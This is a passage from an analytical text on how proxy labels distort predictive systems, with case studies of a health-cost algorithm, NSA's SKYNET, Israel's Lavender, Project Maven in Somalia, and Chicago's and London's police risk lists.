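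The same dependence appeared in the 25,918 felony cases from a large US county between 2013 and 2019. One model used age and number of past arrests, and the other also used whether the latest arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The smaller model predicted the simulated offending better whenever people from those districts offended less than others of the same age and record, and the larger model did better if they offended sufficiently more. Arrest records alone cannot show which pattern holds, though someone who thinks the police go where crime is highest might expect the second and want to keep the district in the model.

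### Health cost and health need

Hospitals sometimes record both the proxy and something much closer to the truth, so researchers can measure the harm from using the proxy. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The extra care was for people with complex health needs, but the developers had trained the score to predict the next year's medical costs. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

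Black and white patients with similar scores had similar costs the next year, but the Black patients were sicker. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. At the 97th percentile, the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The score did not use race as a feature, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of cost had to underrate their illness. They may have cost less because they faced more barriers to care or trusted doctors less.

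To estimate how the health gap affected selection, the researchers simulated a rule that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation closed the gap by swapping patients and did not use a new label.

In a separate experiment, three models were trained in the same way but on different labels. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

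| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients but made the forecast of spending worse. The manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. When it worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, the number of excess chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score fell 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

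Doctors had the final say over enrolment but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that label biases are fixable, and the evidence supports this in their case. But the hospital already had diagnoses and laboratory results to use instead of cost. These are proxies too, and they probably miss some illness among people who seldom see a doctor. Courts have no comparable record of crimes the police never discovered, so a better label for offending would be much harder to find.

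### Why held-out tests miss the fault

Data held back for testing come from the same records as the training data, so their labels contain the same errors. A common measure of performance is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen person with the label higher than a randomly chosen person without it, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

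In the version of the example where South has 150 offenders and North has 100, a model that rates North's residents as riskier has an AUC of 0.59 when tested on arrests, but would have an AUC of 0.44, worse than guessing, if tested on offending. A model that correctly rated South's residents as riskier would get 0.41 in the test on arrests, and the developers would reject it. Tal calls the assumption behind such testing the "label-matching conception of accuracy", under which a model that reproduces every test label counts as 100% accurate.

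Test results can also influence which label developers choose. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare. Most had to use existing data, and they were often stricter about performance than about validity. One used an AUC of 0.7 to decide whether to go ahead with a project. Another, who wanted to predict complications of diabetes, began with heart disease, found it hard to predict and switched to kidney function. The input features included biomarkers closely related to kidney function, which may have made the new label easy to predict. The goal was only to demonstrate a method, and this participant would have worried more about the problem if the model were to be used in a clinic.

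Careful thought can still reveal problems that accuracy tests miss. A third data scientist had a model that predicted the results of coeliac disease tests with good accuracy. They then realised that doctors had tested only patients who already seemed ill, while the clinic wanted to screen everyone. The team couldn't solve this problem and dropped the project.

An experiment in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026) isolated the effect of performance figures on the choice of label. Its 48 participants were science and engineering students who had taken at least a course or tutorial in machine learning. They had to choose a label for students whose mental health, or academic performance, had suffered because of COVID-19. They had 55 candidate labels, each made from one or two survey answers. The software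 immediately trained a model on any candidate and reported the model's recall.

Participants who received no recommendations began with relevant labels and moved towards ones that were easier to predict. They and the participants who saw candidates ranked by recall chose less relevant labels than those who also saw a relevance rating. Guo and colleagues call this "performance bias". A language model produced the relevance ratings and the main analysis used the same ratings, which favours the participants who had seen them, but the pattern held when the researchers used the participants' own judgements of relevance. Professionals with years of experience in a field might be less prone to this bias than students with fifteen minutes for each task. The students did not seem to notice it, and typically described their final choice as "moderately relevant" whichever version of the software they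 used.

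## Finding people who resemble known suspects: SKYNET and Lavender

Intelligence agencies searching for members of a hidden group usually start with a few people they are sure belong to it and millions they know nothing about. They rarely have a list of people they know to be innocent. The US National Security Agency (NSA) faced this problem in 2012, when its analysts tested its SKYNET program on Pakistani phone records to find al-Qaeda's couriers. Intelligence officers who used Israel's Lavender system said it marked tens of thousands of men in Gaza as suspected militants.

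SKYNET and Lavender both used resemblance to known suspects as a proxy. The evidence about SKYNET includes test results in slides by NSA analysts, while most of the evidence about Lavender is anonymous testimony that the Israeli military disputes.

### Learning from positive cases alone

Positive-unlabelled learning trains a classifier on some known positive cases and many people whose status is unknown. In their survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Bekker and Davis (2018) give the example of medical records, which usually list the diseases doctors have found but not the ones a patient doesn't have. A patient with no diabetes diagnosis may be healthy or may never have seen a doctor.

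As before, let Y be 1 for people who belong to the category and L be 1 for people with the label, who here are the known cases. Suppose that every known case is genuine. The records then contain missed cases but no false entries, and the earlier equation for label errors shortens to

P(L=1|x) = e(x) × P(Y=1|x)

Here e(x) is the share of true members with features x whom the agency has identified. A model trained to distinguish known cases from everyone else estimates the left-hand side.

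If the known cases are a random sample of all true members, e(x) has the same value, c, for everybody:

P(L=1|x) = c × P(Y=1|x)

According to Bekker and Davis, Elkan and Noto's *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* showed that such a model ranks people correctly even if developers treat everyone without a label as innocent during training. If an agency has identified one in ten couriers at random, every score is a tenth of what it should be, so a score of 4% means a 40% chance that the person is a courier.

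Agencies seldom find suspects at random, though. They find them by watching particular places, routes and people. If officers recognise every courier they watch and no others, e(x) is the chance that a courier with features x is under surveillance:

P(L=1|x) = P(watched | courier, x) × P(courier | x)

The score now depends on both chances, much as the arrest score depended on police patrols in North and South. If officers watch one border crossing closely and another hardly at all, people who use the first can score higher even if fewer of them are couriers.

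Bekker and Davis show that the ranking stays the same if e(x) depends only on the true chance and rises with it, much as it did when errors were concentrated in borderline cases. This could happen if officers noticed the most obvious couriers first. But Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, point out that known cases may also be the ones that were easier to obtain. How easily an intelligence agency identifies a courier can depend on where it has informants, which has little to do with who is a courier.

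An agency that knows e(x) can correct for it by dividing each score by e(x). An agency that doesn't know e(x) can't tell whether a low score means that a person is unlikely to be a courier or that officers are unlikely to notice couriers of that kind. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) calls this an ill-defined problem, which researchers can solve only by adding assumptions, such as that selection depends on only a few features. Bekker and colleagues found in tests that accounting for selection bias improved classifiers even when they did not know how the selection worked. An intelligence agency has records of whom it watched, so it could attempt such a correction, but not for kinds of couriers that nobody has ever caught, because their e(x) is zero.

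### SKYNET's seven phones

The NSA analysts described their experiment in *SKYNET* (2012), a top-secret slide presentation that later leaked. They had identified seven phones used by couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders, each by its phone number and SIM card. They wanted to find other phones that "behave similarly" among about 55 million that had appeared in Pakistan and not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. They chose not to trace calls from known suspects, so someone could score highly without ever contacting one.

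The analysts used metadata, which record when and where people use their phones but not what they say. They calculated 80 features for each phone, such as its average number of incoming calls per day. The couriers' phones moved around more than typical Pakistani phones.

To test a classifier, the analysts left out each of the seven phones in turn, trained on the other six and checked whether the program could find the one left out. They compared the couriers' phones with 100,000 random phones, whose owners they assumed were innocent. Their first method scored phones by how close they were to the couriers' average. With all the features and a threshold that missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 20% of the random phones. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lowered the false alarm rate to 0.18%.

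To get more training examples, they searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and collected the phone numbers in them. They kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. With these added, the false alarm rate fell to 0.008%, again at a threshold that missed half the couriers.

These extra labels are less reliable than the original seven. A phone number in a report about a courier could belong to the courier's brother or to someone the courier called about a car. The analysts had also picked the numbers partly for their travel patterns, which the features measured, so the new examples would look alike on those features whether or not their owners were couriers.

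Even a false alarm rate of 0.008% would produce about 4,400 false alarms among 55 million phones, and a rate of 0.18% would produce about 99,000. Precision also depends on how many couriers there were, which nobody knows, so the first column of this table lists assumed numbers.

| Assumed couriers | Found at a 50% miss rate | Precision with 99,000 false alarms | Precision with 4,400 false alarms |
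|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

If there were 1,000 couriers, about nine in ten of the people flagged by the better classifier would not be carrying messages for al-Qaeda. The classifier would still do far better than chance, since only one phone in 55,000 would belong to a courier.

Assuming that random phone owners are innocent introduces little error here, because even if there were 1,000 couriers, a random 100,000 phones would include only about two of them. The small samples are a bigger problem. A false alarm rate of 0.008% means eight phones out of 100,000, and chance alone could easily have produced four or fifteen. Seven couriers are also far too few to measure recall. If a program finds four of the seven, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true recall runs from about 18% to 90%. And if the seven were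 typical only of the couriers the NSA had caught, a larger sample of the same kind would not have shown how well the program finds the others.

The analysts ran the classifier on all 55 million phones and looked at the highest scores, so they did not have to flag thousands of phones. This is a sensible way to use a ranking for leads. Among the phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the top score probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist. The slide lists him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood. Zaidan has publicly denied belonging to either.

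A reporter who covers armed groups may travel to the same cities as their couriers and use a phone in similar ways. The metadata could show that he went to Peshawar, but not whether he went to deliver a message or conduct an interview. A "courier" label based on travel will tend to pick up other people whose work takes them to the same places. The slide lists his supposed memberships and his employer, but gives no evidence that he carried anything for anyone.

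The analysts' main evidence that the classifier worked on the full population was that 21 of the top 500 phones were already "tasked", or selected by the NSA for surveillance. A random 500 would have included fewer than one tasked phone on average. The analysts took this as a sign that they were "on the right track".

This result shows that the scores matched the NSA's earlier suspicions better than random scores would have, but it doesn't show that they identified couriers. A good courier detector should find tasked phones, because the NSA would have been watching some real couriers. A program that had learned which people the NSA tends to watch should find them too, and the equation for watched couriers gives a reason to expect these training labels to produce such a program. To tell the two explanations apart, the analysts would have needed to check whether the owners of a sample of the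 other 479 phones were couriers. The slides mention only that many of the untasked phones had interesting travel patterns.

The presentation describes an experiment, and according to its last slide, much remained to be done. The presentation does not show that anyone used a SKYNET score to choose a target or that a strike followed.

### Lavender's scores and its moving definition

Lavender became public in April 2024, when the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call published Abraham's investigation *'Lavender'* (2024). Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that they had used AI to generate targets in the war in Gaza. They said the army relied on Lavender almost completely during the first weeks of the war, when the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The Guardian's *'The machine did it coldly'* (2024), which drew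 on the same six accounts, attributes the 37,000 figure to four of the officers.

In the interview *"Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system"* (2026), Woodcock and Rehak explain how they think the scoring works. Woodcock, a legal researcher, says every person in Gaza gets a score from 1 to 100 for the probability of "membership in or closeness to" a militant group, and everyone above a chosen threshold becomes a target. Rehak, a computer scientist, identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning. The program starts from a few confirmed militants and measures how closely everyone else's data, such as phone locations, payments and family ties, resemble theirs. Rehak's account of the data relies on journalists' investigations, and the Israeli military has not published the method.

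If this account is right, Lavender's scores would have the same weakness as SKYNET's. Israeli intelligence would have known some kinds of militant much better than others, so the scores would partly reflect whom it had been able to observe. The phrase "membership or closeness" also covers two different things, since a fighter's brother is close to an armed group even if he has never helped it.

One officer said the number of people marked changed all the time because it depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When the army used a broader definition, the system started marking civil defence workers and police officers. The officer thought it a waste to bomb such people, who "help the Hamas government" but "don't really endanger soldiers".

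The army could have moved this bar by lowering the threshold, which adds people who look less like the known militants, or by broadening the definition of "operative", which changes who counts as a known militant and therefore what the score measures. If developers include civil defence workers among the positive training examples, the program will learn to give high scores to people who resemble rescue workers. Raising the threshold would not reliably remove these people, since some of them would have scores near the top.

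### What the 90% was measured against

According to the officers, Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that developed Lavender, checked a random sample of the system's predictions and concluded that Lavender was 90% accurate. The army then approved it for wide use. Abraham reports the same finding as "errors" in about 10% of cases, and adds that the system sometimes marked people who had only a loose connection to militant groups or no connection at all.

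The 90% figure was probably the list's precision, meaning that nine in ten of the marked people whom the unit checked were what it was looking for. It cannot have been accuracy across the whole population, because Gaza has more than two million residents and a 10% error rate would mean over 200,000 mistakes, several times the length of the list. On a list of 37,000, that precision would mean 3,700 people were marked by mistake.

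A precision of 90% is hard to reconcile with the longest version of the list, which would have to contain 33,300 real operatives. Prewar American and Israeli estimates put Hamas's military wing at roughly 25,000 to 30,000. Those estimates were rough, and Lavender also searched for members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, who could make up the difference. Even so, the system would have had to find nearly every fighter in Gaza. The unit may have tested a shorter list with a higher threshold, or defined operatives more broadly than the estimates did. Each time the army lowered the threshold, it would have added people with lower scores, among whom mistakes were probably more common than the 90% average suggests.

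It is unclear from the testimony what the unit cross-checked the predictions against. If it used existing intelligence files, it was measuring how well the predictions agreed with earlier suspicions, as the NSA analysts did when they counted tasked phones. Reliable evidence of membership would make the check more informative, but the check would still only measure affiliation. Even an accurate list of Hamas members would include recruiters and financiers who do not have the continuous combat function that the Red Cross test requires.

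Suppose the checkers were right about affiliation in 90% of cases, and four-fifths of the people they were right about had a combat function. Only 72% of the list would then meet the Red Cross test. On a list of 37,000, 10,360 people would not meet it, nearly three times as many as the stated error rate implies. The four-fifths figure is invented for illustration, and the army may never have collected the information needed to replace it with a real one.

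The gap is smaller under the broader American view, which includes support roles, but that view does not cover everyone who works for a government run by an armed group. Police officers and rescue workers are normally civilians unless they join the fighting or the police force becomes part of the armed group, so working for Hamas's government is weak evidence even under the broader view.

Officers could have caught some of these mistakes before a strike. One told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that the person was male. At that speed, reviewing all 37,000 names would take about 206 hours. Checking the person's sex might reveal that a woman was using a suspect's phone, but it cannot distinguish a fighter from a male relative or a policeman. Another officer defended using Lavender for junior militants, saying that there was not enough time in a war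 to build a case against each one and that the army had to accept some errors.

The timing of the strikes made errors harder to notice. The officers said the army preferred to attack suspects at home, where they were easier to find, and used a separate system called "Where's Daddy?" to track when they arrived. A person with a lasting combat function can be a lawful target at home. But a soldier who fires at a man carrying a rocket launcher can see what the man is doing, while the people who bombed a suspect's house had only the earlier classification to go on. If it was wrong, nothing about a man at home with his family would have revealed the error. Two officers said that, early in the war, they were permitted to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one low-ranking militant, so a single wrong label could lead to many deaths.

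### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) calls the main claims "completely false" in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, a statement from June 2024 that was last updated on 19 October 2026. It denies that Lavender selects targets and that the army uses the system to strike targets in breach of international law.

The IDF describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups in Gaza. It says that staff regularly update and verify the data, and that the database is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. Under the rules it describes, analysts may not identify someone as a target solely because the person appears in the database. A trained analyst must assess the intelligence, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result.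 An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians. The rules prohibit strikes on a whole category of people without such assessments.

The IDF also argues that the tools make mistakes less likely. Hamas has tens of thousands of militants and hides its forces among civilians, so analysts have to combine a lot of information from interceptions, images, human sources and captured documents. A database that gathers the relevant information could help an analyst find evidence of a suspect's innocence as well as evidence against it. If officers follow these rules, Lavender provides leads, and its errors matter only when the later checks also fail.

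Parts of the two accounts are compatible. A list that is not officially a target list can still be used as one if officers approve almost every name on it. The IDF describes what its procedures require, while Abraham's sources describe what they did in the first weeks of the war and say that nobody then had to check why the system had chosen a person. But in 2024 the IDF also told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", which conflicts with the testimony about Lavender. The updated page does not mention scores, thresholds or the 90% figure.

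Nobody outside the military has published Lavender's code, its training data or the results of the accuracy check. The sample size is unknown, and so is how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked. The officers' accounts are more credible because they agree with one another and include details that reflect badly on the officers. But they all reached the public through the same journalist, and the Guardian's report does not independently confirm them.

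### Later testimony and legal analysis

In *'NAZA'*, Abraham and the filmmaker Rachel Szor (2026) describe their documentary of the same name, for which they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers over three years. Most were intelligence officers, and all were anonymous. Some of their testimony had appeared in Abraham's earlier investigations, so the 24 soldiers and the original six officers cannot be counted as 30 separate witnesses.

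Abraham and Szor argue that the IDF killed civilians deliberately, and that the presence of a suspect in a house was often incidental. They write that in many cases the suspect was not there. If they are right, a better label would have prevented few of the deaths, because the IDF was not mainly trying to separate fighters from civilians. The IDF denies having had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

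In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (+972, 30 November), Ben Daniel (2026) recounts a report that two days into the war the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November 2023 the army said that it had attacked 15,000. Ben Daniel argues that AI made this increase possible by producing targets quickly and by making mass bombing look like thousands of separate, lawful decisions.

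The growth in targets is consistent with Ben Daniel's argument but does not prove it. The 15,000 targets included buildings, for which the army had another system, the Gospel, and he does not establish how many targets came from each system. According to the same report, Netanyahu also said that he did not care about targets and told the army to bring down buildings. A government with that attitude might have bombed on a similar scale without AI. Ben Daniel responds that officers could not have given so many strikes legal approval without the software. This is plausible, since the officers in 2024 also described commanders shouting for more targets, but testing it would require the army's own records.

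Legal scholars have mostly had to rely on the same testimony. Woodcock and Rehak conclude that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of the laws of war. Human Rights Watch warns more generally in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that protection for civilians will weaken as states treat probabilities "as substitutes for legal assessment". That danger exists even if some details about Lavender are wrong, though the testimony is the most detailed account of how it might happen.

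Better identification would not remove the problem. The Lieber Institute at West Point has published an analysis of the IDF's reported use of facial recognition at checkpoints in Gaza. Andersin's *The Use of the Lavender in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* treats a facial match as probable rather than certain. But even a certain match would show only that the man at the checkpoint is the man in the file. If the file records that he belongs to Hamas, the match gives no further evidence of whether he fights.

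Phone data have a similar weakness. Human Rights Watch (2024) discussed a tool that estimated how many civilians remained in an area. It warned that locations calculated from cell towers are imprecise, and that power cuts and damage to Gaza's phone network would make them worse. Such errors could make the army underestimate how many civilians a strike would kill, even when it had identified the target correctly.

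### Project Maven in Somalia

The American military's Project Maven does a different job from Lavender. It began as a programme to recognise people and vehicles in drone video. In *Maven's dawn*, a study for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) asks whether Maven's arrival changed the harm to civilians.

Shabibi begins with the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A man called Barakat, on his way home from work at an olive press, lost an arm, and his two friends died. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the people in it were farm workers, which a vehicle detector cannot determine however accurate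 it is.

The study mainly covers Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts for the two years on either side. The deaths per strike in this table are calculated from those counts.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
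| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes, but the average strike also became deadlier. The increase does not show that Maven was responsible. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. His administration relaxed the rule that American forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let lower-level commanders approve strikes and used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased strikes and civilian deaths without new software.

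Shabibi acknowledges these other causes and concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. The data support this conclusion, but Maven may still have reduced harm, because the harm might have risen further without it. Palantir, which supplies the Maven Smart System, says the technology is critical to protecting civilians. The journalist Katrina Manson reports in her book on the project that the first models detected objects in unfamiliar terrain with less than 30% accuracy, and at times less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had trained the first models on drone footage from there.

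A stronger study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. Outside researchers cannot do this because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

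## Scoring people by their contacts: policing, deportation and network analysis

Many police forces and armies look for new suspects among the contacts of known ones, so a person can come under suspicion just for knowing a suspect. The analysts who built SKYNET, by contrast, chose not to trace calls from known suspects.

### From contacts to a score

Network analysts draw each person as a point, called a node, and each contact between two people as a line, called an edge. An edge can stand for a phone call, a family tie, a shared address or an arrest together. Four measures are common:

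- Distance is the number of steps from a person to a known suspect.
- Shared contacts are the people whom both the person and the suspect know.
- Degree centrality is a person's total number of contacts.
- Betweenness centrality counts the pairs of other people whose shortest connection runs through the person. If several routes are equally short, each gets a share of the credit.

An agency can rank people by any of these numbers or use the numbers as features in a learned model. Lavender's inputs reportedly include family ties.

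In an invented district, intelligence officers have identified one member of an armed group, its commander. Phone records connect him to his deputy, his doctor, his sister and a taxi driver. The doctor and the driver also each speak to the deputy, the sister and a shopkeeper. The man who plants the group's bombs is careful and speaks only to the deputy.

| Person | Takes part in attacks | Distance from commander | Contacts shared with him | Total contacts | Betweenness |
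|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deputy | Yes | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5.25 |
| Doctor | No | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.67 |
| Taxi driver | No | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.67 |
| Sister | No | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Shopkeeper | No | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Bomb-planter | Yes | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The doctor, the driver and the sister rank above the bomb-planter on all four measures. Even the shopkeeper, who has never spoken to the commander, ranks above the bomb-planter on three.

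The scores are more accurate for the deputy, who has the highest betweenness because he is the bomb-planter's only link to everyone else. But his score depends on the edge between the two men. If they meet only in person, the phone records don't show that edge. The deputy's betweenness then falls to 0.25, far below the doctor's 1.83, and the bomb-planter appears to have no contacts. People who take part in attacks have a reason to hide their contacts that doctors usually don't have.

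### Why contact predicts conduct

People tend to choose friends who resemble them, so someone willing to commit violence probably knows others who are willing too. Friends also influence one another and may recruit one another. People who know each other often share surroundings, including local feuds, recruiters and police patrols.

*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, followed people in Chicago with arrest records for a year from March 2013. Some were linked to an earlier homicide victim, meaning that police had once arrested them with the victim or with someone arrested alongside the victim. Of the 17,754 people with such a link, 64 became homicide victims themselves, compared with 253 of the 855,527 without one. The linked group's rate was about 12 times as high, although most of the victims came from the much larger group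 without links.

These figures concern victims, but about 3% of the linked group were either shot or arrested for a shooting, compared with 0.2% of the others. An agency with few investigators would be foolish to ignore a difference that large.

However, none of the three explanations makes contact an act of participation. Friends who are alike in age, neighbourhood and religion may differ in whether they fight. Someone influenced by a fighter has not taken part until they act, and a brother who grew up in the same house may have spent years trying to talk the fighter out of it. Even in *Scales*, a link to the party was not enough to convict. Contact can be part of an offence because of what is said, as when one person orders another to attack, but a graph that records only that two people spoke omits what they said.

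### Network analysis and the law of targeting

In *Social network analysis and counterterrorism*, Moncrieff, Kilibarda and Gaggioli (2024) argue that network analysis is "fundamentally incompatible" with the rules on whom an army may attack, because its data are not relevant to the legal criteria. The Red Cross test depends on whether a person has a continuous combat function, but an edge in a network shows only a relationship, which may have nothing to do with fighting.

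Analysts must first decide where the group ends, because the graph doesn't show its boundary. If they include only people in frequent contact with members, they leave out a suicide bomber who joins and attacks within days, though he may have a combat function. With a looser rule, the group can grow almost without limit. According to Moncrieff and colleagues, the US government described al-Qaeda's network as vast when it wanted to justify a worldwide military response, and later drew the boundary more tightly when it wanted to show success.

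The links between people are also ambiguous. Some researchers connect two people because they attended the same university or mosque, even if they never met. Fighters swap SIM cards at meetings, and some lend their phones to relatives. Drivers and guides can look like leaders because their work brings them into contact with everyone. One study of Dutch jihadist networks found that some central people were sociable hangers-on whom the others tolerated.

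Research on the "Toronto 18", a group accused of planning attacks in Canada, identified another 22 people who regularly spent time with the 18 but had no active part in the violent plans. Even if all 18 took part, a rule that flagged everyone in this circle of 40 would have a precision of 45%.

Moncrieff and colleagues think the argument holds even under the broader view that all members of an armed group are lawful targets. Relatives, prisoners and people the group has enslaved may live in the same quarters as its members without belonging to it.

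An intelligence officer could reply that all intelligence is circumstantial. Informants lie, photographs mislead, and the law does not forbid attackers to draw inferences from imperfect evidence.

This reply refutes the strongest version of the argument, because contact is relevant to the legal criteria if fighters are more likely than other people to have it. Suppose that one man in 100 in a district is a fighter, and that fighters are 20 times as likely as other men to phone the commander. A man who phones him then has about a 17% chance of being a fighter. That is well above 1%, but still far too low to justify an attack.

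Each further contact adds less evidence than it seems to. A call to the deputy would raise the chance to about 80% if it were independent evidence of the same strength. But the calls are not independent, because a doctor who treats one fighter is likely to treat others, so the second call is only weak evidence that he fights. A recording of him agreeing to carry a bomb would be stronger evidence, though still circumstantial, because it would be hard to explain if he were only a doctor.

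The experience of American forces supports the narrower claim that network analysis is dangerous without other evidence. Moncrieff and colleagues report that in Iraq many other sources of intelligence helped reduce errors. In Afghanistan the military had fewer sources and little time between raids, and analysts made fatal mistakes. One American special operations officer there said that once his unit decided someone was bad, "the people with him are also bad". Nobody has published an error rate for these operations. According to an often-cited estimate, about 90% of drone strikes and night raids used phone data and other intercepts, but that figure covers much more than network analysis.

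Moncrieff and colleagues end with this narrower claim and ask commanders to corroborate what they infer from a network. They accept several other uses of network analysis. It can help lawyers judge whether an armed group is organised enough for the laws of war to apply, and how closely allied groups work together. It helped American soldiers find Saddam Hussein in 2003, when they already knew whom they were looking for. The researchers also accept it in police work. Moncrieff explains in the Swiss National Science Foundation's *Preventive drone attacks based on digital traces are a grey area* that police can use a network to find suspects and then question them, whereas a drone strike is irreversible.

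### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Chicago police used people's contacts to decide whom to approach before a shooting happened. Their Strategic Subject List began as a pilot in March 2013, using a model from the Illinois Institute of Technology. The model estimated a person's chance of becoming a homicide victim from the number of co-arrest links they had to earlier victims, either directly or through one other person. It counted links from the previous five years and gave more weight to recent ones.

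Because the label was whether someone became a victim, even a perfect model would have identified people in danger and given no evidence of what they had done. Yet the police department considered the 426 people on the list "persons of interest". Commanders received almost no guidance on what to do about them, and most told officers to contact them.

The department would not choose people for the list at random, so Saunders and colleagues had to build a comparison group. Police staff had left some high-scoring people off the list, and districts with few high scorers had listed people with lower scores. As a result, many unlisted people had scores similar to those of listed people. The researchers weighted the unlisted people to match the listed group on age, race, arrest history, police contacts and network links, and adjusted for the remaining differences. They then compared the two groups'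 outcomes over a year.

| Outcome | Likelihood for listed people, relative to the comparison group | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting victim | 0.80 | No |
| Homicide victim | 1.04 | No |
| Arrest for homicide | 1.57 | No |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | Yes |

The list did not measurably protect anyone. Homicides in the city fell after the pilot began, but Saunders and colleagues found similar falls when they tested false start dates in the months before it. Only three of the city's 405 homicide victims that year were on the list.

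The increase in arrests is based on nine listed people and five in the matched group, so its size is very uncertain. Listed people also had more contact with the police, but this explained little of the difference. Another explanation, offered by the police, was that officers searched the list for suspects after a shooting. If so, they were looking for the shooter in a forecast of who might be a victim.

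This may have helped them solve shootings, as Saunders and colleagues point out, but an arrest does not establish guilt. *Patrolling the Future* (2020), an undergraduate thesis, found that people eligible for the list were 2.07 times as likely as similar people to be found not guilty of all charges. People with earlier drug arrests accounted for the difference. The difference is consistent with police or prosecutors acting on weaker evidence against eligible people, though acquittals alone cannot prove this.

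By Version 5 of the model, the developers had dropped co-arrest links and used features such as a person's age, arrests and history as a shooting victim. They reported that 29% of the top 400 people on an improved list became involved in gun violence within 18 months, but this figure still combined victims and offenders. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020), the model scored everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years, even for a minor offence, but did not score gunshot victims with no arrest record. By July 2018, 399,412 people had scores.

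Officers misunderstood what the scores meant. Police records identified 16.3% of the people with a Version 5 score as gang members, but one district commander said about 95% were members or associates. An intelligence officer told the inspectors that everyone with a score was a gang member. From 2015, officers also wrote scores into arrest reports, where prosecutors could see them.

The department ended the programme on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal grant ran out. It had made no plan to continue without the grant and had never obtained the model from its developers. The Inspector General also found that scores had not been updated for nearly two and a half years, and that arrests counted against people who had not been convicted. These were good reasons to stop, but the timing suggests that money and planning influenced the decision more than doubts about the label.

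### London's Gangs Matrix

London's Metropolitan Police ran a gang database, the Gangs Matrix, from 2012 until 2024. Officers chose whom to add, so listing relied more on police intelligence than it did in Chicago. That intelligence could include a person's links to gang members. Officers also gave each person a harm score. In 2018 Britain's data protection regulator found that the Matrix did not clearly distinguish victims of gang crime from perpetrators, and that some boroughs kept informal lists of people the police had already removed from it.

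Chicago used a model and London relied on officers, but both made a similar mistake by listing victims alongside offenders. Being a victim of gang violence may predict future involvement, and it may be a good reason for the police to offer someone protection. But an officer reading a mixed list can't tell whether a person on it is a victim or an offender.

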